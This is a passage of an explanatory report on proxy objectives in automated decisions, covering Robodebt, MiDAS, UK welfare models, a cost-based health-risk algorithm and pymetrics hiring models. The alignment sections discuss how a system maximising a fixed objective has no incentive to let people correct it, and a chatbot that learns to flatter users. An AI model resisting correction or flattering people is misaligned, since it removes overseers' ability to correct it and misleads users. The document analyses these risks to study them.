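In 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. It settled a class action for about A$112 million, which the court approved in 2021. The commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, some of which suggested that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. That led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which Beach approved in June 2026. People who had money taken from them can accept A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual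 assessment. Relatives can also claim for psychiatric harm where a debt contributed to someone's death, because many such deaths were documented.

The second settlement also depends on people responding to a letter. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave 6 March 2026 as the deadline for registering, after which people would lose their claim to compensation. About 116,000 people registered in time. One objector pointed out that the first settlement had required no registration, and that many people in this group were unlikely to realise the second one did.

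The government had expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Instead, it returned what it had collected and agreed to pay up to about A$660 million more.

### Five years of warnings

The first warnings came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful, and a policy adviser there added that the resulting debts might be wrong. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed as before. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, knew of the earlier advice and failed to ask why it had disappeared.

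Evidence of false debts accumulated within weeks of the letters going out in bulk. By January 2017, newspapers had reported many cases, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but it continued for almost three more years.

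A single department ran Robodebt and received all the complaints. But it had promised savings that depended on the scheme, and it handled each complaint without changing the averaging rule. When members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department corrected the case before them and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not cite them. In 2019 a recipient called Masterton went to the Federal Court, and the department recalculated that debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method.

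Outside scrutiny helped the scheme survive. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for the legal advice in 2017. Officials first supplied a new opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, and later the 2014 advice with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts on the information available, and ministers cited the report to answer critics. In August 2018 a private law firm's draft advice rejected averaging, but the department that had asked for it never had it finalised. The government changed its position only after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The minister ended the practice that November.

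Central control did make the scheme quick to stop once someone ordered it. One announcement put a nationwide stop to debts based solely on averaged income, and the department could use its records to identify and refund about 381,000 people.

### Missing facts, savings and the law

The false debts came from missing information. With payslips, the computer could have assigned each dollar to the right fortnight, and the person in the example would have owed nothing. The department used to have officers collect this information, but deliberately stopped because the scheme could not produce the promised savings otherwise.

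A government can save money without creating false debts by recovering real overpayments. Robodebt went wrong by measuring success by the value of debts raised, a proxy that could increase most easily where the department had the least information. The plan counted on money from 866,857 mismatches across three financial years, although a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment and officers had already reviewed the worst 20,000 or so files from each year.

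Whether the scheme was misaligned depends on whose interests it was meant to serve. The public seems a better answer than ministers, since Parliament had written the benefit rules for the public and the department's job was to pay people what the law gave them. By that standard, the scheme had the wrong objective from the start. It did roughly what ministers had asked, but it failed them too, because the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff and the savings never reached the forecast.

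The scheme's unlawfulness was a separate fault from its false debts. If Parliament had changed the law to allow averaging, the person in the example would have lawfully owed A$5,850 for 13 fortnights without income. Other people did owe the money, but the government had no legal right to demand it based on an average.

### Michigan's MiDAS

A few years earlier, in 2013, the Unemployment Insurance Agency in the American state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect unemployment benefit fraud and automate accusations. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people by 2015, and the state later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

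MiDAS is usually said to have had a 93% error rate, which means that 93% of its fraud accusations were wrong, not 93% of all decisions on benefit claims. The rate comes only from the cases the state had reviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the total flagged as fraud at 53,633. If the rate held for all of them, nearly 50,000 accusations were false, more than the usual estimate of 40,000. Even 40,000 would mean that about three in four accusations were wrong.

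Michigan's system lacked facts for a different reason than Australia's. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system, MiDAS. MITRE's *Turning Lemons into Reflux* adds that MiDAS could not convert some of the data from older systems and that other records were missing, so it often declared fraud without the information it needed. Michigan did not need to ask claimants for facts that its older systems already contained. Comparing a few hundred accusations with the original files would probably have revealed the fault, but the system ran for almost two years without active human oversight.

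### Machine learning in welfare agencies in 2026

Welfare agencies now use machine learning, and in Britain they mostly use it to decide whom staff should check. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had one such model in use and four in development or testing. DWP also uses AI for tasks that don't involve accusing anyone. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) mentions keeping child maintenance payments flowing and producing staff training materials, and credits the department with piloting and refining new methods before expanding them. By contrast, Robodebt went into full operation before anyone had properly evaluated its pilots.

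The model already in use assesses requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Britain's main working-age benefit. It learned from past cases to estimate the risk of fraud, and it sends the riskiest requests to an employee to approve or reject. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model, saving less than £5 million. That is about 2,300 rejections a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP would not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

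DWP's fairness analysis, which Trendall also describes, found that the model flagged foreign nationals more often than British nationals, but staff rejected the same share of flagged requests in both groups. The model also flagged people aged 35 and over more often, and staff rejected a smaller share of their flagged requests. The result for age is more worrying, because a model that is too suspicious of a group will tend to find less fraud among the people it flags in that group. But this comparison is reliable only if staff judge flagged requests without prejudice. Amnesty International told the committee that DWP's data systems do not allow any test for racial or gender bias. DWP has promised to retrain the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked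 into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter without further action.

Outsiders can check little of this because DWP withheld details in 17 fields of the model's public transparency record, arguing that fraudsters could use them. The Australian commission recommended that governments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny. DWP could allow such scrutiny by showing the details to auditors without publishing them.

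*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claimant receives the right amount. DWP said that staff would make all the decisions. A minister had said in October that no AI or machine-learning model refers claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The test is compatible with the minister's statement, because a review is not itself a fraud investigation and a member of staff checks the claim before any accusation.

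The arrangement resembles what Australia had before Robodebt, when a suspicious record led an officer to open a file. There is a good case for using a model at that stage. According to the National Audit Office, only 20% of the claims that DWP reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. At that rate, finding 20,000 incorrect claims takes 100,000 reviews. A model that doubled the rate would find as many with 50,000 reviews and spare 50,000 people with correct claims an unnecessary check.

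Those who remain still bear the burden of a review, and a faulty model could place that burden on the same kinds of people repeatedly. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect millions of claimants to go through a review in the coming years. Staff can correct a false suspicion about a claim the model selects, but they will not see errors in the claims it passes over, including cases where DWP pays people too little.

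## A US health-risk algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so health systems rely on software to pick the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science*, and found that it gave Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients. Unlike Robodebt, which produced false debts because it lacked facts about when people had worked, this algorithm had detailed records, but its makers had trained it to predict what patients would cost instead of how ill they would be.

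### From insurance claims to a risk score

By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm in the study used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race, to predict their total medical costs for the current year. That prediction was the patient's risk score. The hospital that supplied the data automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. For patients with lower scores that were still above the 55th percentile, their own doctors considered whether to enrol them.

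Cost seemed a reasonable choice at first. Sick people need more care, insurers already record every payment, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Illness is harder to measure because no single number captures a person's health.

Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, scores and target. They also had medical records and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the scores with patients' actual costs and health.

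### Equal scores, unequal illness

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

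An ordinary accuracy test would therefore not have revealed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure, and that the model would have passed too.

Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers. Poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time away from work and children, and some Black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. When patients went without care for any of these reasons, the lower spending reduced their risk scores.

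To estimate how many patients this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They took a White patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this with new pairs until the two patients were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The exact figure depends on counting conditions, which gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure, but the laboratory results make it unlikely that the counting explains the bias itself.

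### Training the same kind of model on illness

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models had the same inputs and differed only in what they learned to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
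| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The group's share of total costs fell by about a quarter, so the new target was less useful for finding the costliest patients. The 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, at least partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, whereas a model has to predict them.

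Doctors had a say in who joined but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had filled the same number of places with the patients the new model predicted to be sickest.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The fix took little work because the company could keep its data and training process, and it could reach every customer through a new version.

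Using several suppliers offers little protection when their algorithms share a proxy objective, and it would probably not have prevented this problem. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that switched to a rival product, or averaged the scores of all ten, would probably have underestimated how ill the same patients were.

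### Health-risk tools since the study

In 2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* described care-management algorithms as still often predicting future spending. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes a model at UC Davis Health in California, which serves about 160,000 patients. Rather than spending, the model predicts whether a patient will need an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit within 12 months. Its developers compared predicted with actual visits by race, gender and neighbourhood.

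That comparison is useful, but the cost model would have passed a similar one. If one group goes to hospital less often than another when equally ill, a model can predict visits accurately for both and still underestimate how ill the first group is. Hospital visits are still probably a better target than total cost, judging by the results for avoidable costs in the table.

Developers can also compare targets before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for this called AEquity. The researchers tested it on the three targets in the table and report that the records of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased one.

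According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026), insurers have long used AI to process claims after treatment and now also use it to help decide which patients to flag and which treatments to approve in advance.

### What optimisation takes from unmeasured aims

A principal usually wants several things and can measure only some of them. If a system gets credit only for the measured ones, and money or staff time is limited, it can raise its score by taking resources away from the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this leaves the principal worse off than before. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes and makes these assumptions:

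- The principal is better off with more of any attribute.
- Resources limit the attributes jointly, so that beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The system's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps improving that objective until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

They also assume, roughly, that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad for the principal. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the feasible states that give the principal at least u form a closed and bounded set.) They prove that under this assumption the system will eventually push the principal's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

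For example, suppose a clinic has 100 nurse hours a week to divide between preventing hospital stays, which it measures, and relieving pain, which it doesn't. Each service gains one point of value whenever its hours double and loses one whenever they halve. With a hours of prevention and b hours of pain relief,

value = log₂ a + log₂ b, where a + b = 100

The clinic starts with 20 hours of prevention and tells a scheduling system to maximise log₂ a.

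| Hours of prevention | Hours of pain relief | System's score | True value to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.32 | 10.64 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.64 | 11.29 |
| 80 | 20 | 6.32 | 10.64 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.63 | 6.63 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 6.64 | 3.32 |

The clinic benefits at first because it had too little prevention. Past 50 hours the true value falls, and the last step halves it while raising the score by 0.01. A manager who looked only at the score would see steady improvement.

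The outcome depends on the assumptions. If a contract guarantees ten hours of pain relief, the value cannot fall below about 9.8. If the clinic always valued an hour of prevention twice as much as an hour of pain relief, however little pain relief remained, moving every hour to prevention would be right, and the theorem's condition would fail. The theorem therefore applies to an incomplete objective only when people want some of everything and the system is powerful enough to take nearly all of something away.

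### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people try to use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

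*Regressional.* Any measure contains some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose patients' need and the error in their scores are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. Among patients who score four points above the mean, need then averages only two points above the mean. Marking down extreme scores can correct for this, but if the same formula is used for everyone, the ranking does not change and the programme admits the same patients.

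In an *extremal* failure, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule that links its readings to storm damage will fail in the worst storms. The relationship can also be a simplification that leaves out something negligible in normal conditions but important at the extremes.

In the *causal* case, acting on the measure can break its link with the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' recorded grades raises the grades without teaching the pupils anything. Similarly, an insurer could lower its predicted costs by paying for less treatment, without making anyone healthier.

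*Adversarial* failures happen when other people exploit the measure for their own goals. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives a modern example from electricity markets. Some of these markets set prices with a known formula, and the owner of a power plant can move prices by choosing when to close it for maintenance, as the energy company Enron legally did.

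Cost already understated Black patients' illness before anyone used it to select patients, so the care-management algorithm doesn't quite fit Goodhart's wording. The closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is a measure with an additional cause that its designers ignored, since cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Random differences between cost and need would have affected patients of every kind, but because access differed by race, the differences put Black patients at a disadvantage wherever hospitals used the score.

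How far a system should optimise an imperfect measure depends on how wrong the measure can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. A measure that is usually close but occasionally very wrong can be more dangerous to maximise than one that is always slightly off, because maximising it tends to select the cases where it is very wrong.

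### Choosing a better target

The 84% reduction is good evidence that a better target can work. But the researchers could find the fault only because they had health data to compare with the cost data. The manufacturer might not have noticed it from cost data alone, however much it collected.

The new target, a count of chronic conditions, is also a proxy. Medical records contain mostly conditions that doctors have diagnosed, so people who seldom see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The count may therefore still understate the needs of the patients whom the cost model overlooked. If hospitals learned that extra diagnoses got their patients a place, some would record more diagnoses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that the inputs matter too. Past visits to specialists, for example, may improve a forecast of spending mainly by showing who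 has good access to care.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that gaps in an AI's objective are fundamental, not just the result of poor engineering. It compares the objective to a contract, which can never cover every situation. Human workers fill the gaps by considering what their community would regard as wrong, and the paper argues that AI systems will need to do the same. Designers can write down some of these limits, such as a robotaxi's duty to stop for a school bus, but they can't list them all.

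### Revising the objective

If no fixed objective is complete, people can keep changing the objective. In the clinic, the right target is prevention until it has 50 hours, then pain relief. If the scheduling system moves ten hours a week from pain relief to prevention and staff review it every four weeks, prevention has 60 hours at the first review, and the true value is still 11.2. If the system moves 20 hours a week, no pain relief is left by then.

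Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that regular updates guarantee improvement if people always target the attributes that matter most at that moment, the system wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the system might be wasteful, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once. They also consider forbidding the system from changing anything its objective leaves out. This prevents the harm, but a designer would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. In the clinic, where every hour is already in use, this rule would also prevent any improvement.

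Designers can build a system that is uncertain about what people want and learns from how they respond, instead of relying on people to rewrite the objective. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed this in 2016, and researchers now call it an assistance game. Suppose a system can enrol a patient in a programme of home visits. The patient knows whether the visits would be welcome or intrusive, but the system can only estimate a 60% chance that they would be welcome, which would be worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that they would be intrusive, which would be worth −10 points.

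- Enrolling the patient without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking first, and enrolling only if the patient agrees, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The system does best by asking the patient and accepting a refusal, because the refusal is information about the goal it is trying to achieve. If it were certain that the patient wanted the visits, it would gain nothing by asking. A system that maximises a fixed objective is always in that position, so it has no incentive of its own to let people correct it.

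The argument depends on the system's assumptions about people. Suppose patients misunderstand the question and answer wrongly with probability e. Asking is then worth 6 − 10e. Enrolling everyone without asking is worth 2, so asking is better only if e is below 0.4. If patients actually err 10% of the time, asking is worth 5. But if the designers assumed that patients err half the time, the system would calculate the value of asking as 1 and enrol everyone without asking.

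Learning does not necessarily correct such mistakes. A system might infer need from visits to the doctor, on the assumption that people go whenever they are ill. If one group needs ten visits a year but makes only seven because the clinic is far away, the system will estimate that the group needs seven. More data will increase the system's certainty in the wrong number, and once that certainty is high, it will calculate that asking people would add no information. A chatbot that learns from users' approval has a similar problem if people approve of flattery.

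Designers could allow for possible barriers to care, but records of visits alone would not show whether a patient with seven visits needed seven and faced no barriers, or needed ten and faced large ones. The system would need separate evidence, such as the blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used. A system that is uncertain about its objective is still better than one that is falsely certain, because asking people can then improve its decisions. But people's power to stop a system should not depend on the system's own estimate of whether they are right.

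### Insurer, doctor and patient

So far the system has had a single principal. In health care the insurer wants to control spending, the doctor wants to treat the patient in the surgery, and the patient may care most about avoiding pain or another trip to hospital. Suppose a programme has one free place. Enrolling Ann would save the insurer $9,000 and spare her one month of illness. Enrolling Ben would save $3,000 and spare him four months. If a month without illness is worth v dollars, Ben should get the place when

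3,000 + 4v > 9,000 + v

which means when v is more than $2,000. Better predictions of the savings and the illness would not settle what v should be. An assistance game does not settle it either, because the insurer and Ben would give different answers and both could be honest. They would also have reason to exaggerate, like the factory managers who reported their costs to the planner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work.

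Medicare, the American public insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, faces this conflict in its trial of AI for prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment in advance. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that federal officials say prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights campaign group, sued for records of the programme and obtained about 1,000 pages. Cohen (2026), in the foundation's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reports that the records show widespread delays and denials of care and contain reports of patient harm. The delays are clearly bad, but the denials are harder to judge, because officials introduced the check to refuse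 some requests, and a refusal is a mistake only if the patient should have had the treatment.

Insurers also differ in how often they deny prior authorization requests, with rates ranging from 2% to 25% in 2025 (Hughes, 2026, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*). The figures are not specific to AI, and some of the difference may come from the treatments each insurer reviews. A single system for all insurers could make decisions consistent, but whether patients benefited would depend on whose standard it adopted.

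Care management could reasonably split the decision, with the insurer deciding how many places to fund, doctors deciding what counts as need, and patients deciding whether to accept a place. The cost-predicting algorithm combined the first two decisions, so a measure that suited the insurer's budget also determined which patients got priority. Prior authorisation is harder to split because when an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient often goes without it.

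## One vendor's hiring models across 156 employers

A hiring vendor may build a separate model for each employer, so the employers seem to decide independently even though they rely on the same tests and methods. The vendor pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games, gave researchers its records from December 2018 to December 2022. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. No earlier study had followed the same applicants across many employers that used one vendor's algorithms.

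### From online games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as processing speed, trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. pymetrics stores the results and reuses them if the person applies for another position within 330 days. Someone who plays badly because of a headache therefore has the same poor results in every application to a pymetrics client for most of a year.

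For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 players who already do the job at that firm from random player profiles in the pymetrics database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees play. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. pymetrics recommends only applicants who score above 0.5, although some clients ask for finer grades.

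The average position attracts 2,404 applications, and the models recommend 58.2% of them. Few employers could read the rest, so Bommasani and colleagues count any application the models don't recommend as rejected. They don't know what each hiring manager did with the recommendations.

The score is a proxy objective. The employer wants people who will do the job well, but the score measures how closely an applicant's gameplay matches that of current staff, who may include some poor workers.

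The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, linking 142 pairs of employers. An applicant who failed at one company in such a pair would get exactly the same score at the other. But very few people in the data applied to both companies in a pair, so most of the evidence concerns different models that one vendor built in the same way.

### Rejection from every position

Systemic rejection means that every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Some of it happens by chance. If each position had a 41.8% rejection rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03).

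Bommasani and colleagues calculate this baseline from the actual rejection rates of the positions people chose. For someone who applied to firms X, Y and Z, it is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one from each firm's pool, would all have been rejected. *Picking on the Same Person*, an earlier paper by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), introduced the term outcome homogenisation for cases where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. It divides the observed rate of such cases by the rate expected if the decisions were independent, so a ratio above one means that failures fall on the same people more often than chance would produce.

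Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% got no recommendation, about three times the roughly 3% expected if the decisions were independent. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, where independence would predict well under 0.1%. The observed rate was above this baseline for every number of applications. The result for four applications is more reliable, because 35,712 people applied to exactly four positions. Only 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 20 people. People who apply to ten positions may also be unusual, because those who find a job sooner stop applying.

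Repeated use of the same model probably explains some of the excess. The 1,746 positions shared only 555 models, so the same model could assess a person more than once if they applied for several jobs.

To find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its models. They obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Every one of these applicants would have received recommendations from at least 52 models, or about 11%.

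Nobody applies for 495 jobs in different trades and countries, and an accountant gains little from a model's approval for warehouse work. The researchers therefore also limited each person to models that had assessed at least one applicant in common with the models that person had actually faced. This gave the average person 145 models, compared with 1.23 in reality. Within these limits, people had to apply to 25 positions before the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

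That rate is an average, and some people would need far more applications. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, the chance of getting no recommendations would still be about 6%. A recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter, who may then reject it.

### Would separate employers have agreed anyway?

The independence baseline is too low a standard for judging the algorithms, because employers who decide separately will still agree about some applicants. Suppose four firms share no software and never consult each other. Half of all applicants have a 30% chance of rejection at each firm, and the other half have a 70% chance because they have fewer of the skills that firms want. The average rejection rate is 50%, so the baseline for rejection by all four firms is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The true rate is the average of 0.3⁴ and 0.7⁴, or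 about 12%. Systemic rejection is twice the baseline even though the firms have made no shared mistake.

Models can also agree more often because they get better, as Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) suggest in *Monocultural Biases*, a study of language models choosing between invented job candidates.

Bommasani and colleagues try to address this problem by comparing the pymetrics data with data from an earlier experiment. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies that did not all share a screening system. Systemic rejection in that experiment was about as frequent as it would be if the companies' decisions were independent. For example, 58.2% of the fictitious applicants with two applications heard from neither company, compared with 57.7% expected under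 independence. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

This comparison is much weaker than it looks. The economists designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were no strong or weak candidates for the companies to agree about. They also generally didn't send an identical application to several firms, so Bommasani and colleagues matched applications on name, race, gender, club memberships and similar details, and treated the matches as the same person. The same 108 companies would almost certainly have agreed more about real applicants.

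The experiment is better evidence about prejudice. The applications differed in details such as names that suggest a race, so a prejudice common to all 108 companies would have repeatedly shut out the same fictitious applicants, and there is little sign of that. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) cite a related finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant rejected by one of these firms could often get fairer treatment at another.

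Other evidence suggests that shared methods produce shared failures, though not always. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that commercial systems in several fields tended to fail the same people, and that this mostly persisted as the systems improved. In the 2022 experiments, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals, but building on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task. A shared component is therefore a reason to test for common failures, but it doesn't establish that they exist.

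An applicant's game results were the component that employers using pymetrics shared most fully. A model trained on different employees may weight those results differently, but it cannot detect that the applicant was ill when they played the games.

### Racial gaps that the averages hid

Under American employment guidelines, a hiring test has adverse impact when a group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. By this standard, pymetrics looked fine overall. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had earlier published a similar result.

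The guidelines, however, apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position that had enough applicants who stated their race, they found gaps that did not appear in the overall figures.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
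| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

If the models had recommended every group at the most successful group's rate in the affected positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. The shares of affected positions are corrected for multiple testing, because when many tests are run, some will look significant by chance. Without that correction, the shares are 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

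A simple example shows how the average conceals this. Suppose ten positions each have 100 Black and 100 White applicants. For nine of the positions, the vendor's models recommend 56% of the Black applicants and 58% of the White applicants. For the tenth, they recommend 35% of the Black applicants and 58% of the White applicants, a ratio of 0.60. Across all ten positions, they recommend 53.9% of the Black applicants and 58% of the White applicants, a ratio of 0.93, so an auditor who saw only the totals would find no problem.

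Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs but disfavours it for finance jobs, and said they found roughly this pattern (Smith 2026, *Q&A*). But few positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so dilution probably did more than cancellation to hide the gaps.

The games don't ask for names or show faces, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before a client uses it. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games works as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone near the poverty line may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learn from each client's current staff, who may not be very diverse. Bana told Smith that the study has no causal evidence, so both explanations are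 guesses.

About 60% of applicants also did not state their race, so the true number of affected applications is probably higher, although the percentages could be wrong in either direction. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers cannot tell whether a less discriminatory test would have served the employers equally well. Kline and colleagues found discrimination against applications with distinctively Black names at 7% of the positions in their experiment. They measured discrimination differently, so the two studies don't establish whether pymetrics treated Black applicants worse than separate employers would have.

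Centralisation made the gaps easier to find. The researchers got comparable records for 1,746 positions through an agreement with one company. If the 156 employers had used their own tests, each would have had to consent separately. An auditor still has to divide the records properly, however. A New York City law passed in 2021 requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but an official example of the calculation appears to merge data from several employers, which would hide gaps of this kind.

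### Two firms and one ranking

In a simplified case where two firms each hire one person, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse hires overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

Suppose two firms are each hiring one of three candidates. Dana is worth 10 to either firm, Eli is worth 1 and Finn is worth nothing. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. A ranking is either correct (Dana, Eli, Finn) or mistakenly puts Dana last (Eli, Finn, Dana). A firm's own interviewer makes that mistake 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a vendor's algorithm. However, the algorithm gives both firms the same list.

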